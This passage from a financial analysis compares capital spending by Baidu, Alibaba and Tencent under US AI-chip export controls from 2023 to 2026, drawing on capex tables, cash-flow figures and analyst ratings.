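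Baidu's case for spending more depends on how quickly customers pay for the new capacity. Li said in November 2026 that the payback period on AI cloud investment was getting shorter. 财新网 reports that Baidu's three largest GPU Cloud customers by contract value had signed multi-year renewals, one of them for six times as long as before. It also cites Goldman Sachs's finding that more customers were paying in advance. By the middle of the year, these prepayments had made no visible difference to customer deposits and deferred revenue due within a year, which fell slightly in the first half, from RMB13.1 billion to RMB12.8 billion.

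Other analysts were more worried about profit. Baidu's adjusted earnings per share for the second quarter of 2026 were 27% below forecasts. Morgan Stanley downgraded the shares to "Sell" the day after the results, with a price target of US$80, according to a list of ratings on Google. Citi and Jefferies still had "Buy" ratings on the same list, with targets of US$188 and US$181. The wide range of targets suggests that analysts disagreed more about the value of Baidu's AI businesses than about a single quarter.

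Before the third-quarter results, Deutsche Bank cut its forecasts of Baidu's adjusted net profit by 15% for 2026 and 14% for 2027. It warned that the shift from advertising towards cloud services, which earn lower margins, could reduce profitability, as Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) reported. The results bore out the warning, with gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of services, falling from 41.2% to 35.4% in a year, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026).

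He pointed instead to operating cash flow of RMB2.8 billion in the third quarter as a sign of "solid cash generation and financial health". That figure is before capital spending, which was more than twice as large.

Baidu's US shares fell 5.4% on 16 November 2026, the day of the results, and its Hong Kong shares fell 5.8% the next day to HK$70.90, their lowest close in five years. Capex may have been one reason, but advertising revenue had also dropped 22%, and 凤凰网 cites a Reuters report that some investors thought Baidu's models were falling behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and others. At that price Baidu was worth HK$193.8 billion, or about US$25 billion, less than Macquarie's estimate for Kunlunxin alone a year earlier.

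## Alibaba and Tencent under the same chip rules

Alibaba is an e-commerce company that also runs China's largest cloud business. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and earns much of its income from video games. Both bought chips under the same US export controls as Baidu. In 2024, Baidu's capex fell by 27%, while Alibaba's and Tencent's both more than tripled. This difference suggests that the controls alone did not determine how much Chinese companies spent. In 2025, all three spent more than the year before, but less in the second half than in the first.

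### Three sets of figures

The companies measure capex in slightly different ways. Alibaba, like Baidu, reports the cash it paid. Its fiscal year ends in March, so the table groups its quarterly results by calendar year. To calculate free cash flow, Alibaba uses a narrower measure of capex that excludes land and office campus construction. The difference is usually small, but it reached RMB3.6 billion, or 12% of capex, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026).

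Tencent's capital expenditure (capex) figure covers computer equipment and software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property other than media content. It differs from the cash Tencent pays for capex in the same period. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reports capex of RMB19.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, but capex payments of RMB22.4 billion.

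The 2023 figures for both companies are approximate. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that Tencent's capex was US$3.4 billion in 2023, or about RMB24 billion, and US$10.7 billion in 2024. Alibaba's figure in the table is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow. That difference also includes changes in merchant deposits, which can distort a single quarter by several billion yuan, but for the whole of 2024 it was within 2% of reported capex.

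| Capex, RMB billion (share of revenue) | Baidu | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Q2 2023 | 2.7 | 6.2† | – |
| Q3 2023 | 3.5 | 4.0† | – |
| Q4 2023 | 3.7 | 8.2† | – |
| Year 2023 | 11.2 (8.3%) | about 20† (2%) | about 24 (4%) |
| Q1 2024 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 13.4* |
| Q2 2024 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 13.4* |
| Q3 2024 | 1.6 | 17.5 | 13.4* |
| Q4 2024 | 2.3 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Year 2024 | 8.1 (6.1%) | 72.5 (7.4%) | 76.8 (11.6%) |
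| Q1 2025 | 2.9 | 24.6 | 23.3* |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8 | 38.7 | 23.3* |
| Q3 2025 | 3.4 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 19.6 |
| Year 2025 | 12.1 (9.4%) | 123.8 (12.2%) | 79.2 (10.5%) |

*Average for the period, from the yearly total minus the other quarters. †Estimate; the yearly figure includes a small allowance for the first quarter.

### Alibaba: a cancelled listing, then a building programme

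Alibaba's first response to the October 2023 chip rule was much more pessimistic than Baidu's. Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2023 Results* (2023) warned that the rule might prevent its cloud business from offering some products and fulfilling existing contracts. Alibaba also dropped its plan to spin off and separately list the cloud business, because the controls had "created uncertainties" about the unit's prospects.

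Alibaba may have had reasons besides the chip controls. Its cloud revenue had grown by just 2% in the quarter, which would have made the shares harder to sell. On the same day, Alibaba put off listing its grocery chain Freshippo, which does not depend on AI chips, while it evaluated market conditions.

Alibaba increased its capital spending after the rule took effect. In the first quarter of 2024, the first full quarter under the rule, its capex was RMB11.2 billion, and Alibaba said most of the increase from a year earlier went into cloud infrastructure. Baidu's capex fell 44% from the previous quarter in the same three months. By the last quarter of 2024, Alibaba was spending nearly three times as much as in the first.

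In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest RMB380 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about RMB127 billion a year. Its total capex in 2025 was close to that annual figure. Alibaba said it spent about RMB120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, which was 95% of its capex in that period. Baidu doesn't publish this breakdown, so its total capex is a less reliable guide to its AI spending than Alibaba's is.

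Alibaba's capex peaked in the second quarter of 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. It then fell by 19% in the third quarter and 8% in the fourth. Excluding spending on land and offices, the fourth-quarter fall was about 19%.

Cloud revenue growth, meanwhile, rose from 18% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the last, and late in the year management said it could not add servers as fast as customer demand was growing. Lower spending during faster growth suggests that supply was limited. The export controls are an obvious possible cause, but a shortage of memory chips or finished data centre space would have had the same effect.

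Alibaba also has its own chip designer, T-Head. By March 2026 T-Head was producing an AI chip at scale for training and inference, and Alibaba said the unit "now contributes meaningfully" to its supply of cloud infrastructure. As at Baidu, in-house chips may mean that 2025 capex understates the computing power Alibaba added.

### Tencent: a stockpile, a surge and a missed target

In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough to develop at least two more generations of its Hunyuan model. A week later, Robin Li told analysts that Baidu's reserve would last a year or two.

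Tencent sharply increased its capital spending in 2024. Its average quarterly capex over the first nine months was more than double the 2023 average, and nearly half of the year's total came in the last quarter. The increase came before the United States restricted the H20, so Tencent could have been buying that chip legally, but its accounts do not break down capex by type of chip.

In March 2025 Lau said that capex would rise to a "low teens" percentage of revenue that year. Fortune (2025) put this at more than US$10 billion, based on analysts' revenue forecasts. Tencent's actual capex was 10.5% of revenue. If "low teens" meant 12% to 13%, Tencent fell short by RMB11 billion to RMB19 billion, at least as much as Baidu's entire capex in 2024.

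In November 2025, Tencent's management told analysts that capital spending would be below its earlier guidance because of the availability of AI chips, and that the company had not changed its plans for AI. This is the most direct statement from any of the three companies that a lack of chips lowered its spending.

Tencent's finances support this account, because it had the money to meet its target. In 2025 it spent about RMB73 billion buying back its own shares, almost as much as its capex, and its net cash still rose from RMB76.8 billion to RMB107.1 billion. In May 2025, however, Lau had given another possible reason to buy fewer chips. He said that Tencent's existing high-end chips would last for several more generations of model training, and that better software could reduce the number it needed for inference.

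Tencent's computing capacity probably grew faster in 2025 than its capex, which rose by only 3%. The book value of its property and equipment rose by RMB69.7 billion, or 87%, after about RMB26.6 billion of depreciation. Tencent must therefore have added about RMB96 billion of property and equipment, RMB17 billion more than its capex. Its long-term prepayments and deposits fell by RMB18.3 billion over the same period. Plausibly, Tencent paid for some equipment in late 2024 and received it in 2025, which would have softened the effect of the later shortage.

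### Why Baidu cut back when the others did not

The 2024 figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of chips. All three companies had lost access to the A800 and H800 but could still buy the H20 and Chinese chips. Alibaba and Tencent together increased their capex by about RMB105 billion that year. Baidu's capex fell, though it would have needed only RMB3.1 billion more to match its 2023 level.

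Supply may still have limited Baidu in a narrower way, if suppliers served their largest customers first and left smaller buyers waiting. But Baidu's executives did not complain of this when they discussed chip supply on calls, and Baidu's orders were so much smaller than its rivals' that a modest share of the market would have filled them.

Part of the contrast comes from the companies' different starting levels of spending. Baidu spent 8.3% of its revenue on capex in 2023, the year it launched ERNIE Bot, compared with about 2% at Alibaba and 4% at Tencent, so the two larger companies had more catching up to do. Even after its cut in 2024, Baidu spent only a slightly smaller share of its revenue on capex than Alibaba did.

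This fits the view that Baidu could pause spending because it had bought chips early. But the reserve cannot be the whole explanation for Baidu's cut, since Tencent also had a large reserve and did not pause.

Cash flow explains some of the remaining difference between Baidu and its rivals. Baidu's operating cash flow fell from about RMB36.6 billion in 2023 to RMB21.2 billion in 2024. If it had tripled its capex, as Alibaba and Tencent did, its free cash flow would have been about minus RMB12 billion. If it had kept capex at the 2023 level, free cash flow would have been about plus RMB10 billion. Weaker cash flow can therefore explain why Baidu did not match its rivals' increases, but it did not force Baidu to cut capex.

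Alibaba's operating cash flow also fell, by 16% to RMB159.3 billion. The company raised its capital spending anyway and had free cash flow of RMB85.5 billion.

The size of the cloud business probably mattered too. Alibaba's cloud revenue was RMB146.6 billion in 2025, more than seven times the RMB19.8 billion that Baidu earned from AI Cloud Infra, although the two companies define these businesses differently. A larger cloud company has more customers who might rent a new server, so the server is less likely to sit idle.

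Baidu chose to build less than Alibaba in 2024, although its cloud business was growing faster. Alibaba reported that its cloud revenue rose by 7% in the six months to September, while Baidu's AI Cloud was growing by 11% to 14%. Giving up low-margin project work held down Alibaba's growth, but the company was still building well ahead of its revenue.

Baidu's cheaper Kunlun chips may also have widened the gap. Without figures for how many it installed in 2024, it is impossible to tell whether this effect was trivial or made up a large part of the RMB3.1 billion.

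### A shared slowdown in late 2025

Supply is a better explanation for the second half of 2025. Capex fell from the first half to the second by 20% at Baidu, 4% at Alibaba and 30% at Tencent. The declines followed the US licence requirement for the H20 in April and the Chinese government's campaign against the chip from the end of July. Two of the three companies said at the time that they could not get or install equipment as fast as they wanted.

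Tencent's spending may have fallen most because it has no chip subsidiary comparable to Baidu's Kunlunxin or Alibaba's T-Head, but that does not explain why Baidu's spending fell more than Alibaba's.

Spending in a single quarter is less informative than spending over longer periods. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, capex fell by 42% at Baidu and rose by 51% at Tencent, although both companies faced the same chip rules. Payment dates, delivery schedules and each company's plans evidently affected quarterly spending as much as any change in the controls did.

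### Whether Baidu spends too little

From 2023 to 2025, Baidu spent a slightly larger share of its revenue on capex than Alibaba did, about 7.9% compared with about 7.4%. The comparison somewhat favors Baidu, because much of Alibaba's revenue comes from retail sales and logistics, which bring in large sums at low margins and need few AI chips.

Over the three years Baidu spent RMB31.4 billion, while Alibaba spent roughly seven times as much and Tencent nearly six times. Absolute spending matters for developing models because a training run of a given size needs the same computing power whatever the company's revenue. Lower spending may be one reason some investors have seen Baidu's models as falling behind Alibaba's, but they have also seen them as falling behind those of DeepSeek, a much smaller company.

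By 2025, Baidu was less able to close the gap. Both Baidu and Alibaba had negative free cash flow that year, with Alibaba's at minus RMB25.6 billion. The rise in Alibaba's capex since 2024 equalled 46% of the fall in its free cash flow, and the company also blamed heavy spending on its fast-delivery business. At Baidu, the rise in capex equalled only 14% of the fall. Alibaba could restore much of its free cash flow by spending less on delivery and data centres, but Baidu would first have to replace its lost advertising income.

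### Spending in 2026

Baidu's record spending in the second quarter of 2026 was part of a wider surge among Chinese cloud companies. Its capex tripled to RMB11.4 billion. The difference between Alibaba's operating and free cash flow grew about 70% from a year earlier to RMB67.6 billion, and Alibaba attributed the fall in its free cash flow mainly to cloud infrastructure. Tencent paid RMB59.3 billion for capex, three quarters of what it had reported for all of 2025. Its free cash flow was minus RMB13.8 billion but would have been plus RMB37.6 billion without advance payments for computing power, according to AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*, so those payments came to RMB51.4 billion. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026) reported that Tencent also expected to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026, from RMB18 billion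 in 2025.
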